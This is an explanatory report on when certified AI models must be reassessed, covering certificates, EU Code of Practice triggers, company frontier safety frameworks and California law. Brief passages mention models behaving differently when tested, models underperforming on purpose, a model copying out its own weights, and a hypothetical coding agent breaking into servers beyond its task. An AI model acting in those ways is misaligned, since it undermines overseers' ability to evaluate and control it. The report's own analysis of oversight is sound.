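# When a Certified AI Model Must Be Reassessed: Capability Jumps, Unexpected Behaviour, Material Modification and Changes of Access

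## What does a certificate for an AI model cover, and why can it go out of date?

A certificate for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a formal finding that a particular model or system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. The developer, an outside auditor or a public authority can make this finding. Other industries have long used certificates for lifts, aircraft and medical devices, and standards bodies and legislatures are now extending them to AI.

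A certificate for an AI model can go out of date. Examiners assess one version of the model, with certain protections and available to certain users, often over a few days or weeks. Later the developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools or publish it for download, and users may discover abilities that nobody tested. The certificate then no longer describes the product in use. Reassessment means examining the evidence behind a certificate again, in full or in part. Recertification is the new decision, after that examination, on whether the certificate stands. The practical question is which events should trigger this process.

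### Model, system and deployment

A language model in the narrow sense is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. People rarely use the weights alone. They use a system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, which combines the weights with instructions that a developer places before every conversation, filters that screen requests and answers, and tools such as a web browser. A deployment is a system offered to particular users on particular terms. The same weights can be used in a homework assistant and in an agent with access to a bank's internal network, but the bank can learn very little about its agent from a finding about the homework assistant.

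Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results get harder to interpret as testing moves from a model to a system to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variance. Yet testing the weights alone would leave out much of what matters. Safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) belong partly to the model and partly to the system around it. The access mode, or how people reach the model, belongs to the deployment. The model may be used only inside the developer's own offices, shared with selected partners, offered as a public hosted service, or released as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter.

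A usable certificate therefore has to name its certified baseline, meaning the exact version, safeguards, tools and conditions of access that the examiners assessed. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether a later product is the same as the one they assessed.

### Evaluation, audit, conformity assessment and certification

People in the field use these four words loosely, and the differences affect what a later event can undo.

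In an evaluation, researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to measure what it can do or to look for bad behaviour, as NPR describes. An audit compares what an organisation does with what it ought to do. California's new law on AI verification, for instance, defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Conformity assessment determines whether a product or process meets defined requirements, which may come from a statute or a technical standard. Certification adds a formal statement, from a body with some standing to make it, that the evidence is good enough.

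In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) describe a certification model as a triple ⟨p, ToC, E⟩, where p is the property to be certified, ToC is the target of certification and E is the procedure for collecting evidence. An accredited laboratory carries out E, and if the results support it, the authority issues a certificate that the target has the property. They argue that one triple is not enough for machine learning and propose separate ones for the training data, the training process and the finished model.

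One worked example is a malware detector that has to withstand attackers who disguise their code. The training data passed because a check found no poisoned samples. The training process failed because the developers had used neither of the two strengthening techniques that the scheme required. The model also failed, because it had to catch more than 95 per cent of the disguised samples and caught none. A certificate for the data alone would have been accurate but would have given a buyer little assurance about the model.

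Not every measurement can support a certificate. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, and its partner QuantPi say in lifePR's *TÜV SÜD and QuantPi are joining forces to ensure AI safety* that few established procedures make AI test results statistically valid, traceable in method and usable for conformity assessment. Both companies sell such procedures, so they have an interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with what independent evaluators report.

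### What certification bodies certify in 2026

The most established certificate covers an organisation. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023), the standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products. A company can release a dozen models under one certificate. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, which targets the development and deployment of individual systems.

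BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act Webinar* (2026), a slide deck from the British Standards Institution, compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the quality management duties in Article 17 of the EU AI Act and finds that the standard does not cover those duties as written. A newer standard, EN 18286, follows Article 17 directly. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says that EN 18286 provides a presumption of conformity. However, that presumption depends on the standard being cited in the EU's Official Journal, and BSI's slides from two days earlier listed it as not yet cited.

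Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes, launched in October 2026, that come closer to assessing the product itself. Only the product-level risk assessment currently leads to a certificate. It covers how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a specific "AI product, model, module or system", as BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* puts it. The performance test for language-model applications produces a report on qualities such as correctness and toxicity. It is run on the finished application so that the results reflect the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails. The scheme for high-risk biometric systems is a pilot. It follows the AI Act's procedure, but BSI cannot issue the Act's formal certificate until an authority designates it as a notified body, the Act's term for an approved outside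 assessor.

The EU will require third-party assessment before some high-risk systems can be sold, though Biometric Update notes that the deadline for the relevant category has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Voluntary schemes are emerging in the meantime. Germany's TÜV organisations will begin regular operation of a joint programme in 2027. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* describes the programme as certifying systems in their specific use, with a police force among the pilot partners. A joint venture of TÜV Austria already certifies AI systems for a defined area of application, according to the company's press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI*.

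California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. AB 1405, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from that date bars unregistered people from selling or conducting covered audits. Neither law certifies a model. SB 813 expressly withholds any state endorsement and does not require developers to hire a verifier.

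An earlier version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have gone much further than the enacted law. Private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified AI models and decertified those that fell short. A developer sued for injury or property damage would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if its model held a certificate at the time of the injury. An outdated certificate could therefore have protected a developer in court, and the date it lapsed would have mattered a great deal. The enacted law makes an audit relevant to such a case but not conclusive, and does not address whether the auditor examined the version that caused the harm. It requires procedures for suspending a verifier, on grounds that include conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, but has no equivalent for a model that has changed since its audit.

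No authority appears to issue a general safety certificate for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. This is hard to prove, but indirect evidence supports it. NPR found no law in force that compels outside evaluation of these models, and no agreed standards for how evaluators work with developers or what their reports contain. The international guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems is also unfinished, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists the draft as open for comment until November 2026. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was still consulting on an audit framework in the summer, according to usd's *A5* (2026).

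"Certified" must therefore also cover the nearest equivalents to a certificate. The most important is the risk report a developer writes, once its leadership has approved the report as the basis for a release. Others are an outside evaluator's published findings and the documentation that developers prepare under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. These lack a certificate's formal standing, but people rely on them in the same way, and they go out of date for the same reasons.

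### The premises under a certificate

We can think of a certificate as the conclusion of an argument. For example, a developer might approve a coding agent for sale as a hosted service because it judges the agent unlikely to cause a serious cyberattack. Four premises would support that judgement.

- Capability: even with good prompting, suitable tools and ample computing time, the model cannot carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network.
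- Propensity: on ordinary coding jobs, the agent tends to stay within the systems its user has pointed it to.
- Safeguards: refusals, filters and account monitoring stop most people who ask for help with an attack.
- Users: only identified customers of the hosted service can reach the model.

A trigger is an event or measured value that obliges someone to begin a reassessment. On this view, a good trigger gives reason to doubt a premise the certificate rests on, but need not show that the premise is false. For example, a report that the agent broke into a stranger's server may turn out to describe a faulty test, in which case the reassessment ends and the certificate remains valid.

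| Event | Premise it attacks first | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | Capability | A new prompting method lets the unchanged weights complete an attack that earlier tests put out of reach |
| Unexpected behaviour | Propensity | On a routine job, the agent breaks into a server that nobody mentioned |
| Material modification | Safeguards, and often capability and propensity as well | Further training on a customer's data wears away the trained refusals |
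| Change of access | Users, and safeguards if the weights become public | The developer publishes the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run them without the filters |

In the prompting example the weights have not changed, so a rule that requires reassessment only when the version number changes would not cover it. A material modification is a change large enough to undermine the reasons for certification. In the notation of Anisetti and colleagues, it by contrast replaces the target itself, so the old evidence applies only to the extent that the new target resembles the old one. Their triple has no separate term for users, though a certificate for a general-purpose model can hardly leave them out.

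The premises also depend on one another. If the agent cannot carry out a serious attack, weak filters do little harm, and an examiner may reasonably check them only briefly. Once the capability premise fails, the whole finding depends on those filters and the customer checks. So a jump in capability should often lead examiners to reassess the safeguards too, even if the safeguards have not changed.

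Some of a certificate's premises are weaker than others from the start. Capability findings depend on elicitation, or drawing out all that a model can do, which takes time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model and that it received four, NPR reports. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. When an evaluation is that short, an apparent jump in capability afterwards may only mean that later testers had more time. Findings about propensity have a further weakness, because models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results beyond the settings of the test. He also thinks there is "pretty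 strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal, so the premise has some support.

### Event triggers and calendar reviews

Most existing certificates follow a fixed audit schedule. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation typically faces a surveillance audit every year and recertification every three years, according to NSAI, the National Standards Authority of Ireland. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the companion standard for certification bodies, also allows some responses to events, listing special audits, suspension and withdrawal alongside the scheduled visits.

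A calendar is slow, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose reviews come every T months and a relevant change is equally likely to fall at any time in between. On average it then waits T/2 months for an examiner, which is six months under annual audits and eighteen under a three-year cycle. Now add a trigger that catches a share q of such changes after d months. The average wait becomes

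q·d + (1 − q)·T/2.

With annual reviews, a trigger that catches 70 per cent of changes and a one-month delay after the trigger, the average wait before a change is examined is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 months. The inputs are invented, but the formula shows why it helps to have both a trigger and scheduled reviews. The trigger shortens the wait for changes that somebody notices, and scheduled reviews limit the wait for the rest, which might otherwise never be examined.

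Triggers are likely to miss some changes, because they work only if someone is watching and willing to report. That is usually the developer, who may lose sales by reporting. Several small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them crossing a threshold. A scheduled review doesn't depend on anyone reporting a change, but it can become routine. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

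Another possibility is to certify the process a developer uses to make changes. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is trying this for ordinary software, in a pilot that covers health apps. VATupdate's *BSI introduces process certification for faster ongoing compliance of secure software updates* (2026) describes a certificate for the development process that lasts three years, subject to annual audits, and allows the developer to issue updates without recertifying each version. This would clearly appeal to AI companies, which update their products constantly. But the scheme assumes that a sound process reliably yields a sound product, which is doubtful for a model whose own developers learn how it behaves by testing it after training. Process certification could reasonably spare an AI developer a full examination after every minor update, but the updated model would still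 need to be tested.

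## Which events do current rules treat as triggers?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the fullest set of triggers in use today. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall took effect a year later.

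The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text.

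Each signatory keeps a Framework, which describes how the company manages risk across all its models, and Model Reports, which each cover a particular model and justify the developer's view that its risks are acceptable. The developer normally gives the Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. This report is the Code's nearest equivalent to a certificate, but its baseline is wider than one file of weights. The official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), uses "model" for a family of versions that may differ in fine-tuning, tools and safeguards. The report must describe the versions on offer and how their risks differ.

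### Lighter tests at points the developer chooses

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires developers to run light evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (computing power used to produce answers) or affordances. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for example through the tools and computer systems it can reach. An automated benchmark is enough for these light evaluations, which need not meet the Code's standards for a rigorous evaluation.

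The developer uses these results, along with reports of serious incidents and monitoring after release, to decide whether to look harder at one risk or repeat the full assessment. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

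Running cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely seems a sensible way to use scarce evaluators. However, the Code doesn't specify values for the trigger points. Under Measure 1.1, each developer chooses its own and justifies them in its Framework. One company might test after every doubling of training compute, and another at the end of each training stage. Both could argue that their trigger points were "appropriate", the only standard that Measure 1.2 sets, and the AI Office would have to judge case by case.

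### When a developer must update its Model Report

The main trigger is in Measure 7.6. A developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the developer named in advance has come about. Measure 7.2 requires every Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail.
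- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People's use of the model, or the systems into which they build it, has changed materially or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss, which is a situation that could have become a serious incident and did not.
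- Later developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate. Examples are evidence that the tests were a poor guide to behaviour outside the laboratory, and much better methods of testing.

The list includes events that do not change the model's weights. If a new prompting method lets the coding agent from the previous section complete an attack that it failed in earlier tests, the improvement in testing methods is a ground for an update. Because the list also refers to similar models, a near miss involving a competitor's agent can oblige a developer to re-examine its own, provided that the developer has enough information to regard the two models as similar.

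The advance conditions are probably the most useful item for an outside examiner, because they commit the developer before it knows what will happen. For the coding agent, one condition might be that an outside evaluator gets it to break into a well-defended test network, and another that the developer opens the service to unidentified customers. A vague condition would be much less useful, but the Code does not require conditions to include a number.

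The deadline for reassessment depends on how the ground for it arises. When a developer deliberately changes a model and offers the changed version on the market, it must first finish the full assessment and the updated report. For example, if access to customers' email would materially change what the agent can do, the developer must complete the assessment before launching that access. If the developer discovers a ground later, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" from when the developer becomes aware of it, but doesn't specify a number of days.

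This difference is understandable, since a company can schedule its launches but not its users' discoveries. But the looser deadline applies to the more worrying case, because the model may already have millions of users when someone discovers the new ability. Measure 7.6 sets no date by which the reassessment must end. A precise deadline applies only once the company confirms an updated report. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it, and may take up to 15 more if it supplies an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

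The rule on deliberate changes also applies only to changes that reach the market, so it does not require a developer to finish an updated report before giving its own engineers a stronger version of the agent. The lighter tests in Measure 1.2 still apply, because they cover development as well as release.

The AI Act has a separate test of "substantial modification" for high-risk systems, and European Commission guidelines suggest a one-third compute threshold for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. The test in Measure 7.6 is instead whether the reasons in the developer's own justification still hold.

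### The six-month update and its exceptions

Measure 7.6 also requires developers to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of their most capable models on the market. The update is based on a new run of the full assessment, though again the developer can keep the parts that still apply.

A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

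That last phrase has a technical meaning. The developer starts from a safe reference model, which either passed the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. It must know the reference model well and have no other good reason to doubt its safety. The developer then compares the new model with the reference for each risk. It must foresee no materially different way for harm to occur. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small gain that does not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the models, such as in design or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially. Where measurements are uncertain, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

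*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training a large model, Opus, and two smaller ones, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar protections, most of the safety work goes into Opus.

This avoids a lot of duplicated testing. The inference from a large model to a weaker sibling is fairly reliable for capability but less so for propensity, because a smaller model can score lower on every benchmark and still be more willing to ignore an instruction. The comparison covers propensities, but only through differences that the developer knows about or could reasonably foresee, and a light examination may not reveal those differences.

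The exception for unchanged models may also cover a model whose use has changed. Suppose the agent's weights and tools stay the same for six months while hospitals begin using it to manage their networks. The event rule expressly lists changed use as a ground for an update. But a developer could argue that the calendar rule does not apply, because the exception mentions only capabilities, propensities and affordances. It could make a similar argument about the new prompting method, on the view that the model already had the ability and nobody had found it. In both cases, any duty to update would then depend on the event rule, without the six-month review as a backstop.

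### Incident reports and the yearly review

When a model contributes to serious harm, Measure 9.3 of the Code sets firm deadlines for the developer's initial report to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The reporting period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a late report.

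| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

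The developer then reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. A root cause analysis can come later.

These deadlines apply to reporting, while reassessment has its own timetable. A developer whose agent breaches a company's network must report the breach within five days, but Measure 7.6 only requires it to update its Model Report within a "reasonable" period. Near misses are a ground for updating the Model Report, and the developer must record patterns among them that may be connected to a serious incident, but a near miss on its own has no reporting deadline. This omission is notable for emergent behaviour, because an early sign of trouble is likely to be an agent that does something alarming but harms nobody.

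Measure 1.3 applies a similar test to the Framework. A developer must review it every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or no longer being followed. Possible grounds include a new way of developing models, an incident or near miss, and safeguards that have become much less effective. The review covers the developer's actions over the past year and its plans for the next, so it can reveal that the trigger points are in the wrong place.

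### Trigger clauses in the companies' own frameworks

The Code leaves many details to the developers, so the wording of their frameworks matters. Twelve companies have published such frameworks since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and found that several companies had removed or loosened precise thresholds. The table below lists one change each at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that affects when a company tests a model or what must happen afterwards.

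| Company and revision | Earlier clause | Later clause | Did the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation gains | A Risk Report every three to six months | It announced the new schedule without mentioning the end of the fourfold trigger |
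| OpenAI, beta to version 2 (April 2025) | No such exemption | Models distilled, fine-tuned or quantised from a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | A model can speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, or has done so | A model has speeded up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | It described its thresholds as "sharpened" |
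| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | Do not release a model that tests as high-risk | Release it only with mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Yes |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | A dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK | Each risk, and the overall risk, must be acceptable with a margin of security | xAI published no account of the revision |

Under Anthropic's old clause, a fourfold jump in effective compute was enough by itself to require a full assessment. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a company can double it without buying more chips. The new clause replaces this trigger with a fixed schedule, with an interval no longer than the old six months. Outsiders can check a fixed date more easily than a figure for effective compute, which companies seldom publish. The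 old framework also let the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, order an assessment at any time, and Zhu found no direct counterpart to this provision in version 3.0.

The change of verb in Google DeepMind's threshold may matter more than the loss of "twice", which has attracted the most attention. Under the earlier wording, a model could cross the threshold because it was able to accelerate research. The later wording refers to a model that has already been used to do so, so the trigger may fire only after the effect has appeared. In the company's next revision, in April 2026, however, Zhu counted ten existing commitments that became stronger and six that became weaker.

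OpenAI's exemption directly concerns modified models. It is reasonable for distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and for quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision, because both usually reduce capability somewhat. It is harder to defend for fine-tuning, which can add a skill or weaken a model's refusals. The word "ordinarily" allows OpenAI to test a modified model anyway, but anyone who thinks a case is unusual has to show why.

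Meta announced its change openly, and the later clause may require more evidence, because Meta must show that its protections withstand attack before it can release a high-risk model. It was less open about some earlier edits in March 2025, when it replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The edits narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the frontier to only those that exceed it.

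Numerical triggers remain in some policies. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, replaced the baseline scores in its policy in 2024 but kept its trigger, a score of 50 per cent on a programming benchmark. Naver, a South Korean company, had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced that rule with an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. Microsoft now holds its discussion of how to improve its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

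Some clauses instead allow a company to relax its precautions because of an outside event. OpenAI's framework permits it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at its "High" or "Critical" level without comparable protections. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows it to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, because one company's restraint prevents little harm if a rival offers the same capability to anyone. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that comparing risk with competitors could lower standards across the industry. From a certifier's point of view, a rival's release should prompt a new examination, but such a clause lets a company use it as a reason for weaker safeguards.

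Even where a trigger is clear, it is often unclear who decides whether it has been met. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that companies commonly use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps such as pausing development, without stating who makes the final decision or can veto it. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median overall score was 18 per cent, but a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54 per cent. These scores measure only what companies have written down. A company with a sparse framework may still make these decisions carefully, but outsiders cannot hold it to practices it has not described.

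Zhu also measured how easily a reader could find out about a change. Eight pairs of versions had a published account of the revision, and readers could not fully identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64 per cent) from those accounts. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a general mention, such as a line saying that thresholds have changed, counts as identifying the change. For changes to triggers and thresholds, the two figures are 60 and 18 per cent, which suggests that companies usually disclose that their triggers have changed but often don't say how. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Readers were also less likely to learn of a weakening than of a strengthening.

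These percentages call for caution because Zhu, the sole author, coded the changes with help from language models and without a second human coder. The models agreed poorly on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, although other models that coded a sample reached similar overall rates. The quotations from the frameworks are firmer evidence, since anyone can check them against the documents.

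A certificate that relies on a company's own triggers should name the version of the company's framework as well as the version of the model. In its separate compliance framework for regulators, for example, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in March 2026, and its threshold for automated AI research again in June and July. A finding in May that a model was below the threshold would need to be reviewed by August, even if the model had not changed.

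### State law in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material modification to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the Act does not define "material modification", and that a developer can justify a revision without listing the commitments that changed. He proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text, which Anthropic has published for most of its revisions, would satisfy that requirement.

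SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them. The Act requires disclosure but not a reassessment like the one in the Code. Its penalties depend largely on what the company itself has promised. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for violating a company's own framework, but add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that qualifies its triggers with "as appropriate" faces less risk of a fine than one that commits to a specific number.

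New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

### The dispute over fixed reports

Developers can object that a report every six months is not based on risk. If nothing important has happened, evaluators have to confirm an old result instead of examining a new model that may deserve closer attention. The event rule already requires an update after an important event, perhaps well before the six months are up. The Code's principle of proportionality partly supports this objection, since it ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk, and under it developers need not repeat assessments that remain appropriate.

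Event triggers fail when the developer does not notice the event. Under Measure 7.6, the period for an update starts only when the developer "becomes aware" of the grounds for it, so a company that looks less carefully has fewer updates to make. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, the work that would first reveal an unexpected ability or behaviour.

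The Code includes measures to make developers notice events that trigger reassessment. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release and suggests methods such as bounties for finding flaws and anonymous reporting channels. It also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The evaluators may publish what they find, and developers generally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. This outside testing makes it harder for a developer to remain unaware of trigger events, but the developer sets the criteria for selecting evaluators, and the Code requires only an "adequate" number of them.

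On balance, the calendar rule is worth keeping, but its exception for unchanged models should be stricter. As written, a developer that decides nothing has changed is excused from the examination that might have shown otherwise. The exception would be safer if the developer first had to rerun a short set of current tests on the model and send the results to the AI Office. That would take much less work than a full report, which answers most of the objection about wasted effort. It would also apply better elicitation methods to old models. Anthropic's move to a Risk Report every three to six months suggests that a regular schedule is workable for at least one large developer. Whether six months is short enough depends on how quickly capabilities grow.

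The table sets these rules against the four kinds of event.

| Event | EU Code of Practice | Company frameworks | California's SB 53 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | Light tests at trigger points; updated Model Report if the change is material or better tests undermine the assessment | Anthropic has replaced its fourfold compute trigger with a schedule; Google DeepMind has removed the multiple from its research threshold | No specific trigger for an unchanged model | No common measure of a jump, and no fixed deadline for a jump that someone discovers after release |
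| Unexpected behaviour | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days; incidents and near misses are grounds for an updated Model Report | Most companies score near zero on finding unknown risks | Most critical safety incidents reportable within 15 days | A near miss has no reporting deadline, and the reassessment after an incident has no fixed end date |
| Material modification | Full assessment before a deliberate material change reaches the market | OpenAI ordinarily exempts models derived from one below its "High" threshold | Transparency report for a substantially modified model | "Material" has no agreed threshold, and the Code's pre-market rule does not reach purely internal changes |
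| Change of access | User access is a suggested trigger point for light tests; a material change in use or affordances requires an updated Model Report | Meta requires strong evidence that protections work before it releases a high-risk model | No specific trigger for wider access to an unchanged model | The Code does not list the release of weights among its example grounds for an updated Model Report |

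## When is a gain in capability large enough to reopen an assessment?

Current rules mostly leave developers to decide when a change in capability is "material". A definition based on safeguards gives them less discretion. For certification, a capability breakthrough is a gain that may take a model beyond the level of capability its certified safeguards can handle. Whether a gain qualifies depends on how close the model already was to that level as well as on the size of the gain, so a small gain in one model can qualify when a larger gain in another does not.

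The coding agent's certificate rests partly on the finding that it cannot complete an attack on a well-defended network, so a modest improvement in hacking could invalidate the certificate. If the examiners had instead assumed that the agent could carry out such an attack, and had approved it only for vetted security firms under close monitoring, the same improvement might not affect the certificate. Stelling and colleagues want companies to define the relationship between risk and safeguards with pairs of indicators, so that if a measure of risk reaches a stated value, a measure of the safeguards must reach a stated value too. All twelve companies they studied scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

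*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that a skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor. In one biology study it cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of the work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. Still, it suggests that a jump in the quality of written protocols may not be a breakthrough for a novice, though it could be for a trained virologist with a laboratory.

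### Compute and elapsed time

The triggers that take the least work to apply use training compute or elapsed time instead of measuring capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how some companies screen planned training runs by the number of arithmetic operations. A run below the threshold can skip the detailed assessment unless the model is specialised, for example trained mainly on biological sequences. Some developers also carry out a fuller assessment after a set period, however far from dangerous the model appears to be.

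The one real advantage of a compute trigger is that it can apply before the capability exists, because the developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts. But it misses every gain that needs no further training, and these gains are the most likely to affect a model already on sale. A trigger based on elapsed time eventually catches every gain, but it doesn't show whether anything has changed or where the examiners should look.

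### Jumps on general benchmarks

A developer can also compare a model's test scores with those of a model it has already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes a few days. If the earlier model was far from any threshold of concern, a modest rise needs no further work, since even a large measurement error would not bring the new model near the threshold. A small rise can matter if the earlier model was close to the threshold. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large an increase will trigger a full assessment. Developers can also supplement tests of particular thresholds with general indices. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the model's trajectory on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, as part of its evaluation of autonomy.

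The main weakness of measuring gains by benchmark scores is that models can reach the maximum score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Its successor cannot score higher on ExploitBench, however much better it is at finding and using security flaws. Below the maximum, gains of the same size can also differ in importance. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent may reflect a few easier questions or the one skill that an attacker was missing.

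Benchmarks can also miss a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the examples of operating a computer and reasoning at length. A model might gain either ability while scoring lower on older tests. The Forum advises developers to have specialists judge whether such an ability changes the risks. It also treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible reason for further testing, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

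### Tests for specific dangerous capabilities

The most direct approach is to test for the harmful capability itself. In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators check whether the model can do a task whose difficulty, experts think, currently stops people from causing severe harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with a virus. In a threat simulation, they have the model, or people using it, carry out a large part of the harmful process in a safe setting.

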